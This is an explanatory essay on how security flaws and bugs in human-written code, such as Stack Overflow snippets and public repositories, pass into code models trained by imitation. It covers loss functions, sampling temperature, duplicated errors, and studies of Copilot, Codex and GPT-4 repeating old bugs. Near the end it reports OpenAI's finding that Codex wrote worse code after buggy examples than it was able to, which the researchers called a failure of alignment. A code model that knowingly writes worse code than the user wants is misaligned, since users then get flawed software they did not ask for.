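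In *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the static analyser Cppcheck on 646,716 snippets from data released in December 2018, and it found weaknesses in 11,748. Snippets that people had revised more often were more likely to have improved, with 30.1% having fewer weaknesses after one revision and 41.8% after three or more. This encouraging result implied that ordinary editing gradually removes flaws.

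Using data from 2022, Jallow and Bugiel found weaknesses in 30,254 snippets, and the corresponding rates of improvement were only 3.1% and 7.4%. Their comparison with the original study can't cleanly separate changes in the code from changes in the tools, so it doesn't establish that Stack Overflow had become much worse. They used a newer version of Cppcheck, which may detect different problems, and had to drop a tool that the original study used to exclude other programming languages. The original researchers hadn't reported which version of Cppcheck they used, so Jallow and Bugiel tried 15 versions to find the closest match.

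The share of weak snippets that had a weakness in their first version was almost the same in both studies, at 92.6% in the original and 93.1% in the repeat. Most flaws in this code were therefore there for the first reader to copy. Most of the weak snippets had also never been revised (69% in the original and 81% in the repeat).

Hong, Woo and Lee (2021) built Dicos, a tool that looks for insecure snippets by examining their edits. They reasoned that people often reveal a flaw by fixing it. Dicos compares the first and latest versions of a post and looks for three signs: a change to a security-sensitive function call, a change in the order in which the code runs, and security-related words in the surrounding text. If it finds at least two, it classes the older code as insecure. It flagged 12,458 of 668,520 edited posts about C, C++ or Android. Hong and colleagues then searched about 2,000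 popular C and C++ projects and found insecure snippets in 151.

The original researchers checked a selection of the flagged posts by hand and found that 91% were insecure. Jallow and Bugiel got 11% on the newer data, which would make the tool almost useless for this purpose. They attribute the fall to changes on Stack Overflow, but that may not be the whole explanation, because they also had trouble with the old data. After they repaired bugs in the published program, it flagged 26,550 posts from the same release instead of 12,458. Different repairs or different standards among the human reviewers may account for part of the drop from 91% to 11%. Jallow and Bugiel didn't repeat the search for copies, so the figure of 151 projects, which relies on the same detector, remains untested.

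The results for Python improved. An earlier Python study had found insecure code in answers to 18.1% of its questions, and the repeat found it in answers to 4.9%. This comparison is also rough, because the newer sample had fewer than half as many snippets even though it had more answers.

The two studies whose results held up were both by Fischer's group and concerned Java cryptography. One is the Android study, and the other tested a tool that steers readers towards safer snippets. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few people know enough about cryptography to spot and correct mistakes in such code. If so, ordinary editing is least likely to improve the code that most needs expert attention.

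### An experiment with 54 developers

All these studies use existing code to infer how it got there. In an experiment, researchers can instead give programmers a task and control where they look for help.

In *You Get Where You're Looking for*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) had 54 developers write security-related Android code in a laboratory and gave them different sources of information. Those who used Stack Overflow wrote the code that worked best but was the least secure. Those who used Android's official documentation wrote more secure code, but less of it worked. Jallow and colleagues, describing the same experiment, add that people who used books also tended to write more secure code.

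Because the researchers supplied the sources, the difference in security is less likely to come from careless or hurried programmers preferring Stack Overflow, who would write less secure code whatever they read. The experiment was small, and participants worked for a few hours in a laboratory rather than for months on a real product, where a colleague might review the code. The difference between groups also does not show which lines people pasted. Some participants may have copied an insecure snippet, while others may have taken only the general idea from it.

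The result makes it hard to dismiss Stack Overflow as a bad influence that programmers should avoid, because they found the working code they went there for.

### Why the skill and the flaw arrive together

A programmer who pastes a snippet copies its flaws along with the skill it demonstrates. In the XML example, the skill is knowing which Java classes to combine and in what order, and the flaw is a missing setting on one of them. To avoid the flaw, the programmer would have to know that the setting exists, and someone who knew Java's XML tools that well might not have needed the answer.

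Sometimes the flaw comes from something the demonstrator left out. Fischer and colleagues found encryption examples of fewer than five lines that specified "AES" but no mode, so Java defaulted to one called ECB. ECB encrypts identical blocks of text identically, which lets an observer see patterns in the data. The most widely copied insecure encryption snippet, present in 18,000 apps, used this mode. A programmer would naturally check such code by encrypting a message, decrypting it and comparing the result with the original, but this wouldn't reveal the flaw because ECB decrypts messages correctly.

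The empty trust manager attracts developers because of its flaw. Developers often test an app on a server whose certificate was not issued by a recognised authority, so Android refuses the connection and reports an error. The snippet removes the error and lets the app connect. Earlier research cited by Fischer and colleagues found that some developers had turned off TLS protection for testing and forgotten to turn it back on.

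Choosing code because it works can therefore increase the share of flawed code. Suppose half of the available snippets skip the certificate check, and that on a test server these work 90% of the time while the others work 30% of the time. If programmers keep whatever works, the share of flawed snippets among those they keep is

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{works}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75.$$

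The numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever insecure code is more likely to pass the test. If both kinds passed equally often, as they would for the encrypted message, testing would leave the insecure share at one half.

Copying can also spread good practice. In the Android study, 4,012 apps contained a secure hashing snippet and only 14 contained an insecure one. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people on Stack Overflow already knew which hash functions to recommend. A reader who knew nothing about hashing could paste code from their answers and get a sound result.

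## Why a learner that imitates reproduces errors

A language model rarely copies a whole snippet, but it can still learn the snippet's flaws in training. Behaviour cloning scores a model by how well it predicts what demonstrators wrote, so a model with the best possible score makes their mistakes as often as they did.

### The best score goes to an exact copy

Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the model gives to an action $a$ (the next token) in a situation $s$ (the code so far). The cross-entropy loss, averaged over $N$ recorded choices, is then

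$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Take one situation that many demonstrators faced, and let $q(a)$ be the share of them who chose $a$. The average loss in that situation is

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log \pi(a) = -\sum_a q(a)\log q(a) + \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the demonstrators, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the demonstrators' shares. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi(a) = q(a)$ for every action. The loss is therefore smallest when the model reproduces the demonstrators' mix of choices, including the bad ones.

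Suppose 30 files contain the database lookup. Nine programmers wrote their own versions, all with a placeholder. A tenth pasted the visitor's name into the query, and that snippet became popular, so 21 files contain a copy of it. The insecure version makes up 70% of the data. If the model treats all 30 files as the same situation and writes the insecure version with probability $p$, its loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

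The slope is zero when $0.7/p = 0.3/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.7$.

| Probability of the insecure version | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |

A model that nearly always wrote the secure version would have the worst loss in this table. It would also have the worst loss on new files with the same mix of secure and insecure code, and developers often use loss on held-out data to judge whether training went well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, warns that demonstrations may contain errors and recommends testing the trained system on whole tasks as well as checking its loss.

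Real models only approximate this ideal, and their input includes more than the lookup itself. If careful programmers also write noticeably different code around their queries, a model can learn to write the insecure version more often after sloppy code than after careful-looking code. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists errors copied from training data as one of several causes of false statements by models, and notes that later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions.

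### Temperature

A trained model gives probabilities, and the program that runs it still has to pick a token. Sampling temperature, written $\tau$, is a setting that changes the probabilities just before the pick:

$$P_\tau(a) = \frac{\pi(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are, and our model writes the insecure lookup 70% of the time. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability before rescaling, so the insecure share rises to $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or about 84%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always takes the most likely option, and every lookup is insecure.

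If only 6% of the demonstrations are insecure, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the insecure share of the learner's output to $0.0036/(0.0036+0.8836)$, or about 0.4%.

| Insecure share of the data | Output at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.2 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 27% | 0% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 73% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99% | 100% |

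A low temperature removes rare errors and strengthens common ones. Near the middle, a small change in the data can reverse the result.

The table covers only the case of two options that differ at a single token. Real programs can often be written securely in several ways, and the secure demonstrations can be split among them. If 40% of demonstrations use one insecure form and 20% use each of three secure forms, a learner that always picks the most likely form will write insecure code every time, even though 60% of the demonstrations are secure.

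### Chess models that outplayed their demonstrators

Because a low temperature removes rare errors, an imitator can outperform the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when this can happen. In its model, a randomly chosen expert labels each example, and the learner has unlimited data and can fit any pattern. As in the derivation above, the ideal learner's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward at temperature 1 is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's.

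A lower temperature turns the average into something like a vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that the learner beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most likely action would beat the best expert. They give two cases where it does: a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks an output completely at random, and a group of experts who are each reliable in their own area and choose at random outside it. The proofs assume that all experts face the same range of situations and that the learner meets no situation that was impossible in training.

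Researchers trained small language models on chess games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players below a certain rating, and learned to predict the next symbol in the written record of moves. The training data included neither the rules nor the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at roughly 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass those players.

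Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the weakest of the three models, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because stronger players' moves vary less, leaving fewer random errors to remove. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, but could measure it only in positions that occurred often, which excludes much of the middle of the game.

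In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect with simulated experts. They invented a set of facts about fictional people and places, gave each expert the correct version of only 20% of them, and replaced the rest with random substitutions, such as the wrong country. A model trained on text from 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave the answer it rated most likely. The experts made different mistakes, so the right answer was usually the most common one.

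### How copying defeats the vote

Programmers share errors because they copy each other's code. Suppose ten programmers each write their own lookup, and each has an independent 10% chance of making it insecure. The chance that most of the ten versions are insecure is about one in 7,000. Then suppose other people choose one version, without regard to security, and paste it until it appears 21 times. That version outnumbers the other nine combined, so the chance that most of the lookups are insecure rises to 10%, even though no programmer has become more likely to make a mistake.

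If $n$ voters each have the same chance $p$ of being wrong, and their errors have an average correlation of $\gamma$, the variance of the share who are wrong is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\gamma\bigr)$$

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this formula to explain why adding more models to a vote may not make it more reliable. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same point as an effective number of independent voters:

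$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

In the example, two files drawn from the 30 contain copies of the same snippet with probability $(21 \times 20)/(30 \times 29)$, or about 0.48. Copies are always right or wrong together and the other pairs are independent, so this is also the average correlation. The formula then gives an effective number of two, which means the majority among the 30 files is no steadier than it would be with two independent programmers. The snippet found in 180,388 Android apps is an extreme case, although some of those developers may have written it independently.

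Learners can also make the same errors without copying one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 language models answered multiple-choice questions. On questions that some of them got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Some of the agreement is chance, because each question had only a few wrong answers. A vote can also score below its best member even when errors are independent, if enough of the other members are weak. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the majority often outvoted a model that had the correct answer.

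A shared error is also easy to learn because it is consistent. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to make the systematic mistakes that students make. The models needed 2,000 correct examples of each type of problem to solve 90% of problems correctly, but they learned many misconceptions from far fewer, though some took more.

A model can outperform the specialists it imitates if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose one programmer gets 90% of database code right and 20% of page layouts, and another has the opposite strengths. Each is right 55% of the time across an equal mix of the two. If each writes 80% of the code in their own field, the combined data is right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2$, or 76%, of the time in both fields. A model trained on it would be right more often overall than either programmer, even at temperature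 1.

Abreu and colleagues proved a version of this condition for two experts and confirmed the effect in simulations, where models became nearly perfect even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. They propose this as a way around shared misconceptions, but the simulations drew each expert's wrong answers at random, so they didn't test a mistake that most non-experts share. Public code may also lack the necessary specialisation, because almost every web programmer has to write database queries, whether or not they know anything about injection.

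### Removing duplicates

The 21 copies of the popular snippet add 21 identical terms to the loss. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for behaviour cloning with a weight on every choice, and ordinary cloning sets every weight to 1. In that formula, the 21 copies are equivalent to one copy with a weight of 21.

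Removing duplicates undoes this. With one copy of each snippet, the example has nine secure demonstrations and one insecure one. The ideal model writes the insecure version 10% of the time at temperature 1 and about 1.2% of the time at temperature 0.5. If the model always picks the most likely option, it never writes the insecure version. The developer gets this improvement without knowing which snippet is insecure.

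The remedy depends on recognising copies, though. A program that compares whole files will miss one snippet pasted into 21 otherwise different projects, and a search for exact matches will miss copies in which someone renamed a variable. The remedy also doesn't help when 21 programmers make the same mistake in code they wrote themselves.

Removing duplicates can also discard useful evidence. If the nine secure programmers had all typed identical lines, the program would keep one secure snippet and one insecure one, and the model would write each half the time. That is still better than 70%, but it no longer reflects that nine people independently chose the placeholder and only one didn't. When most people copy a good example, as they did with hashing in the Android study, removing duplicates reduces the good example's majority.

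### Errors the learner adds

Imitators also make mistakes that no demonstrator made, and these can compound. A code model might call a function that doesn't exist. It then has to continue a program unlike anything in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists imperfect demonstrations, limited data and limited model capacity as reasons a learner drifts from the behaviour its expert intended. However, the mathematics of compounding shows that inherited errors need a different remedy.

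Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier that year. Suppose a learner disagrees with its demonstrator with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the demonstrator encounters. Over a task of $T$ steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, its total cost satisfies

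$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's own cost. The square appears because there are $T$ chances to make the first mistake, and that mistake may spoil up to $T$ steps.

Suppose a programmer writes a 100-step program with three database lookups and always pastes the name into the query. If each vulnerability costs 1 and nothing else goes wrong, $J(\pi^*)$ is 3. A learner that disagrees with this programmer once in a thousand steps could have a cost as high as 13, of which 3 is inherited and 10 comes from its own compounding errors. A perfect imitator would still have a cost of 3.

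Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), attacks the compounding errors in four steps:

1. Train a first model on the demonstrator's examples.
2. Let the model attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

The model therefore sees how the demonstrator would recover from the model's mistakes. For a code model, a programmer might take over a half-written program that calls the missing function. If a single mistake does limited damage once the demonstrator takes over, the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, apart from a constant. But $J(\pi^*)$ remains in the bound. When the half-written program reaches a database lookup, the programmer pastes the name again, and the model gets another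 example of the flaw.

Later theory suggests that compounding is often less severe than the $T^2$ bound implies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that a model trained with the logarithmic loss can avoid the extra growth in its shortfall as tasks get longer, provided that the total reward has a fixed range and the model can represent the demonstrator exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't increase the learner's shortfall. The shortfall is again relative to the demonstrator, who, they emphasise, can follow any policy and "is not assumed to be optimal".

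The assumption that the model can represent the demonstrator is important. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the model can't, any training method resembling next-token prediction leads to errors that grow with the length of the text, relative to those of the best model of the same type.

### Asking the same person again

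More examples from the same demonstrator mainly give a more precise estimate of what that demonstrator does. If a programmer pastes the name in 70% of lookups, the estimate of that rate settles at 70% as examples accumulate. It is within about eight percentage points after 30 examples and within about one after 3,000.

When mistakes are instead random, asking the demonstrator again can still reveal the correct choice. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an expert who takes the right action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws one from a noise distribution. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed by a learner that only has recordings grows exponentially with the length of the task. Long recordings are rarely free of mistakes; at a 5% error rate, only about one 100-step demonstration in 170 is. If the learner can ask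 the noisy expert about situations it reaches itself, the number of rounds it needs grows much more slowly with task length.

In one experiment, a small model was trained to add 31 numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and after its first error it produced only random tokens. Ordinary behaviour cloning learned nothing, and neither did two existing methods that query the teacher about the student's own output. Sriraman and colleagues' versions reached perfect accuracy. They differed from the existing methods mainly in that the student always produced its most likely token before querying the teacher.

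The theory also shows where this stops working. If the learner doesn't know what the noise looks like, it may have no way to tell the right action from the noise. Sriraman and colleagues therefore assume that the expert has one right action in each situation, and that

$$\eta(1+\rho) < 1$$

where $\rho$ is the largest share of the noise that any single action can receive. The right action appears at least $1-\eta$ of the time and any particular wrong one at most $\eta\rho$, so the condition requires the right action to be more common than every individual mistake. Suppose the expert is wrong 70% of the time. If the errors divide equally among ten different mistakes, each appears 7% of the time, while the right action appears 30% of the time. The left side is 0.77, and the learner can find the right action. If the expert always makes the same mistake, the left side is 1.4, and the mistake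 looks like the expert's normal behaviour.

### When most demonstrations are flawed

Many methods for learning from mixed demonstrations also assume that most of the demonstrations are good. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *Good in Bad (GiB)* for a program that removes the bad parts of robot demonstrations. They write that the model is more likely to learn the undesirable behaviour if poor demonstrations dominate.

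Differences between demonstrators can help a learner separate good actions from bad ones even when good actions aren't in the majority. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a model to guess which demonstrator produced each action. If some people make a mistake more often than others, the mistake is a clue to who was acting, and the learner can use such clues to sort actions into two groups. The sorting doesn't show which group is good, so the learner may get every label backwards, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations fit a person's behaviour equally well. Pan and colleagues settled this by asking an expert to check five actions, and found that checking just one worked about as well.

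A new imitation method was tested on simulated robots with six artificial demonstrators, whose flawed actions came from a partly trained controller. In the hardest test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were good. On a four-legged robot, plain behaviour cloning scored 1,473 and the new method scored 5,932. Another imitation method that received only the good actions scored 5,542.

This shows that an imitator can recover good behaviour from a small minority of demonstrations, but the researchers gave the program valuable help by setting the share of actions it kept as good to the correct value, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The demonstrators also had the same good and bad habits and differed only in how often they used each. The method also requires knowing who produced each action. GitHub records who added a piece of code to a project, but that person is the wrong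 demonstrator if they pasted the code from Stack Overflow.

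## Evidence that code models inherit flaws from human code

In theory, an ideal imitator reproduces the flaws common in its training data. Real code models aren't ideal, and their developers usually train them further after pretraining. To show that a model inherited its insecure code, researchers need evidence that the training data contained such flaws, that the model writes the same ones, and that it wouldn't have written them without those demonstrations. The last kind of evidence is the hardest to get, because it requires changing the data and retraining the model.

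### Known vulnerabilities in a training collection

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for files in the second version of The Stack that programmers had since corrected. They used World of Code, an archive that records the history of nearly all public software projects. Git, the system that GitHub uses to track changes, identifies each version of a file by a fingerprint of its contents. The researchers could therefore find a training file in the archive even if it had been through several projects. Their audit had three steps:

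1. Look up each file's fingerprint in the archive.
2. Find any later change, in any project, that replaced that exact version of the file.
3. Read the message that the programmer attached to the change. Words such as "fix" or "bug" indicate a correction, and a CVE number indicates a known vulnerability.

The most heavily cleaned edition of the collection has about 87 million files. In a random sample, 10% of the files had a newer version, and programmers had described about 14% of those newer versions as fixes. If the sample is representative, roughly 1.3 million files in the cleaned edition contain a mistake that had already been fixed. Jahanshahi and Mockus then searched the whole cleaned edition for known vulnerabilities and found 19,944 files with a vulnerability that a later version fixed, covering 6,947 different CVE numbers. The typical update dated from June 2020, and the collection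 came out in 2024, so its makers could have used the corrected code.

Some of these files may be harmless. When the researchers checked 20 supposed bug fixes by hand, three weren't clearly fixes. A change that mentions a CVE number can also touch files that weren't vulnerable, as Risse and colleagues found with functions in security patches. But the search misses vulnerabilities that programmers fixed without mentioning the CVE number or haven't fixed at all. Just over half of the files in the cleaned edition's sample had never changed, so their histories can't reveal any flaws.

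CVE records mostly describe vulnerabilities in software that other people use. A student's homework with a pasted database query will probably never receive a CVE number, but a model still learns from it. This may be why the 19,944 files, only about one in 4,400 in the collection, seem far too few to explain how often models write insecure code. The audit shows that known vulnerabilities survive careful cleaning, but it doesn't measure how common insecure habits are there. Jahanshahi and Mockus didn't train a model on the files, and they acknowledge that the effect on a model's output is untested.

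### What models write where people went wrong

In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot, GitHub's assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They gave it unfinished programs in which an obvious next line could introduce a vulnerability, and about 40% of its suggestions were vulnerable. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) points out that this figure doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

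One study collected 153 vulnerabilities from public C and C++ projects, each with the patch that fixed it. For each vulnerability, the researchers cut off the file just before the vulnerable lines and accepted Copilot's first suggestion. Many suggestions didn't exactly match either the vulnerable code or the fix. Three graduate students judged whether each of these suggestions was close to either version, without knowing which version was vulnerable.

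Copilot repeated the original vulnerability in 51 cases (33%), wrote the fix in 39 (25%), and wrote something else in the other 63. Asare and colleagues didn't check those 63 suggestions for new vulnerabilities. They concluded that Copilot is "not as bad as human developers" because it avoided many of their mistakes. But the sample contained only cases in which a human had made a mistake, so the human failure rate was 100% by design, and almost any system would beat it. A fair comparison would also include code that people had written securely, to see how often Copilot adds a vulnerability of its own.

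The results also don't establish that Copilot preferred the vulnerable version. If it were equally likely to write the vulnerability or the fix, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 51 to 39 about one time in four.

How often Copilot repeated a flaw depended heavily on the type of flaw. In 16 cases the programmer had failed to neutralise dangerous input, a category that includes SQL injection. Copilot repeated ten of these flaws and never wrote the fix. Some flaws of this kind are omissions. In one example, the programmer had left out a line that sets a variable, and Copilot left it out too, writing the next line of the vulnerable file instead. Any system that continues a file in the most natural way will tend to reproduce an omission, whether or not it has seen that omission before. Copilot did better when the file contained a hint. In another example, the programmer had declared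 variables for two values but checked only one of them for missing data, and Copilot checked both.

Copilot was also more likely to write the fix for newer vulnerabilities. It wrote the fix in 16% of the 51 cases published in 2017 and 41% of the 32 published in 2019, while it repeated the vulnerability in about a third of cases from each year. The reason for the difference is unclear because the samples were small and GitHub hadn't published Copilot's training data.

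Copilot may have repeated the vulnerabilities because it had memorised the files. GitHub reported that Copilot copied passages of more than 150 characters from its training data only about 1% of the time. But in this experiment, 43% of the suggestions exactly matched either the vulnerable code or the fix, and most suggestions were longer than 150 characters. Asare and colleagues found no definitive evidence of memorisation. The files may have been in Copilot's training data, which nobody outside the company could check, or they may have left Copilot few natural ways to continue.

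### Simple bugs and old bugs

Ordinary bugs are easier to collect than vulnerabilities, so researchers have tested models on them at a larger scale. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) studied mistakes, such as calling the wrong method, that a programmer can fix by changing one statement. They cut off Java files just before each of 16,899 such mistakes and asked several models to continue the code. The models included Codex, which OpenAI developed from its language model GPT-3 and which powered the original Copilot. The researchers counted a completion as the bug or the fix only if it contained the whole buggy or fixed statement, ignoring spacing.

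| Model | Cases | Repeated the flaw | Wrote the fix | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (Asare and colleagues) | 153 | 33% | 25% | 41% |
| Largest Codex (Jesse and colleagues) | 16,899 | 26% | 13% | 60% |
| Largest CodeGen (Jesse and colleagues) | 16,899 | 25% | 20% | 55% |
| Largest PolyCoder (Jesse and colleagues) | 16,899 | 23% | 12% | 64% |

The largest Codex model repeated 4,452 bugs and wrote 2,267 fixes. Most completions matched neither the bug nor the fix, and the researchers checked a sample of these by hand and judged about 90% to be wrong. Larger models did somewhat better within the CodeGen family, where the number of bugs per fix fell from 1.94 to 1.30. But size alone didn't solve the problem, since the largest Codex model still wrote 1.96 bugs per fix.

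Programmers had fixed all these bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected Codex's training data in 2020 or later. If Codex had memorised the projects as they stood then, it should have favoured the fixes. However, old versions can survive in copies of a project, and the audit of The Stack, a later collection of code, found millions of outdated files. Codex might therefore have seen some of the buggy versions more often than the corrected ones.

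The bugs that Codex repeated had also lasted longer in the original projects. Programmers typically made 265 changes to the project before fixing a bug that Codex repeated, compared with 106 for a bug that Codex corrected. Long-lived bugs may leave more copies for a model to learn from. Or they may be hard for both people and models to detect, which would explain the difference without any inheritance.

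Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. They compared the next line each model wrote with the buggy and corrected lines. On average, a model produced about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the original bug, rising to 83% for GPT-4o.

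One of their examples comes from a program that compares two shapes, `p1` and `p2`. In simplified form, the mistake looks like this:

```java
PathIterator first  = p1.getPathIterator(null);
PathIterator second = p1.getPathIterator(null);  // should use p2
```

GPT-3.5 made the same mistake as the original programmer, writing `p1` in the same place. It may have learned this from a copy of the buggy file. But a person could make this mistake by copying the first line and forgetting to change the shape's name, and a model could make it by continuing a pattern in the text, without having seen the file. An identical bug is stronger evidence of inheritance when the mistake is unusual and nothing in the surrounding code suggests it.

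Guo and colleagues also tested models on bug-prone lines, where programmers had made mistakes, and on ordinary lines. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of the bug-prone lines correctly and 29.85% of the ordinary ones. This suggests that the bug-prone lines were harder, although a model that had learned the old bugs would show the same difference. Researchers have used Defects4J for years to test programs that find and repair bugs, so recent models may have seen its bugs more often than the ordinary mistakes in public code. Guo and colleagues scored completions by text similarity because a single line often can't run on its own, so a correct line with unusual wording could count against a model.

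All three studies that compared bugs with fixes deliberately chose code where people had already made mistakes, so their percentages don't estimate how often a model writes flawed code in everyday use. Jesse and colleagues cite earlier research that found about one simple bug in every 1,600 lines of Java. A model might repeat a quarter of such bugs where they occurred and still write mostly sound code.

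Models can also pick up careful habits. In a comparison described by He and colleagues, reviewers judged generated code to be at least as robust as human code, meaning able to cope with invalid or unexpected input, in 94.2% of cases. The researchers who ran the comparison suggested that the model had learned to write input checks from programmers who did so.

### Why surrounding code matters

A model trained to predict the next token has a reason to match the quality of the code it is continuing. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and make 10% of their database lookups insecure, while the other half are careless and make 60% insecure. A model that sees an insecure lookup early in a file has evidence that the author is careless. Its best prediction for the next lookup is

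$$P(\text{insecure}) = 0.6\,P(\text{careless} \mid \text{code so far}) + 0.1\,P(\text{careful} \mid \text{code so far})$$

The probabilities on the right come from Bayes' rule, which updates a belief in proportion to how well it predicted the evidence. If each programmer's lookups are otherwise independent, the results are:

| Code so far | Chance that the author is careless | Chance that the next lookup is insecure |
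|---|---|---|
| No lookups | 50% | 35% |
| One secure lookup | 31% | 25% |
| One insecure lookup | 86% | 53% |
| Two insecure lookups | 97% | 59% |

The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is real, because a better predictor will make fuller use of clues about the author, including signs that they write bad code.

OpenAI tested this prediction on Codex in 2021 by giving the model programming problems preceded by examples of finished code. Some examples were correct, while others contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early or a single wrong character. The buggy code usually ran without an error but gave the wrong answer. Codex solved fewer problems after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling the model to write correct code helped only a little.

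The researchers called this a failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't do what the user wanted even though it could have. They regarded a model as capable of a task if any of these methods would make it do the task:

- changing the wording of the request;
- training it further on far less data than it saw in pretraining;
- altering the model directly, or using some other technique that draws out an existing ability instead of adding a new one.

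A model also counts as capable of something if it succeeds at another task that requires the same ability. Under this definition, a model is misaligned when it writes one thing although the user would prefer another, and it is capable both of writing what the user prefers and of telling which of the two the user wants.

Codex wrote better code after correct examples than after buggy ones, which was evidence that it could have done better after the buggy ones. The evidence that it could identify what users wanted was weaker. The researchers asked for correct code and assumed that a little further training would teach Codex to recognise such a request, but they didn't report doing that training.

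The buggy examples may have lowered Codex's score by confusing it, if they were unlike anything in its training data. OpenAI's researchers considered this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of poor code, and they had chosen bugs that commonly appear there. Their answer is reasonable, but it rests on what GitHub probably contains and not on a separate experiment. A useful test would compare buggy examples with correct but equally unusual ones. If both lowered the score by the same amount, confusion would be the better explanation.

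Some of the growth in the gap could come from rising ability alone. A small model that solves only 5% of the problems can't drop by more than five percentage points, however strongly it imitates the examples, while a larger model's score can fall further. Even so, the result contradicts the hope that a more capable model would ignore the bugs and write the best code it could.

The experiment measured wrong answers, but OpenAI's researchers expected the same pattern for insecure code. Newer models seem less prone to this, and in tests from December 2025 they did not pick up vulnerabilities from a single example. In the invented numbers above, one insecure lookup raises the chance of another from 35% to 53%, so a pure imitator should have shown some effect. Training after pretraining plausibly explains the difference, since developers now use it to make models follow instructions instead of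 merely continuing text. But one example is a mild test. A coding assistant may read dozens of files from a project where every query is insecure in the same way, which is much stronger evidence of what code is expected.

### Insecure code with other causes

Models continue to write insecure code despite these changes. In Veracode's 2026 figures, the average pass rate on its security tests was 56%, and Java had the lowest rate of the languages tested. Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits if customers worry about generated code, although that doesn't make its figures wrong. The average is also a poor guide to the best models, and a security score alone doesn't show whether the code works, which is why some benchmarks score both together. Above all, a pass rate doesn't show where the failures came from.

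The models may have written flawed code partly because the prompts in the three studies of old bugs and vulnerabilities didn't ask for secure code. When a programmer asks only for a function that looks up a user, a model may write a short, simple version even though it could write a safer one.

Jesse and colleagues showed how much the prompt can affect the code a model writes. They used a second program to write a comment describing the next few lines, and inserted it just before the original bug's location. With the comment, the largest Codex model wrote 5,149 fixes instead of 2,267. It also repeated more bugs, 5,329 instead of 4,452, because more of its completions matched either the buggy or the fixed code. The commenting program was given the corrected line, so its comment may have revealed part of the fix. When the program was given the buggy line instead, Codex still wrote about 3,880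 fixes, along with about 6,070 bugs.

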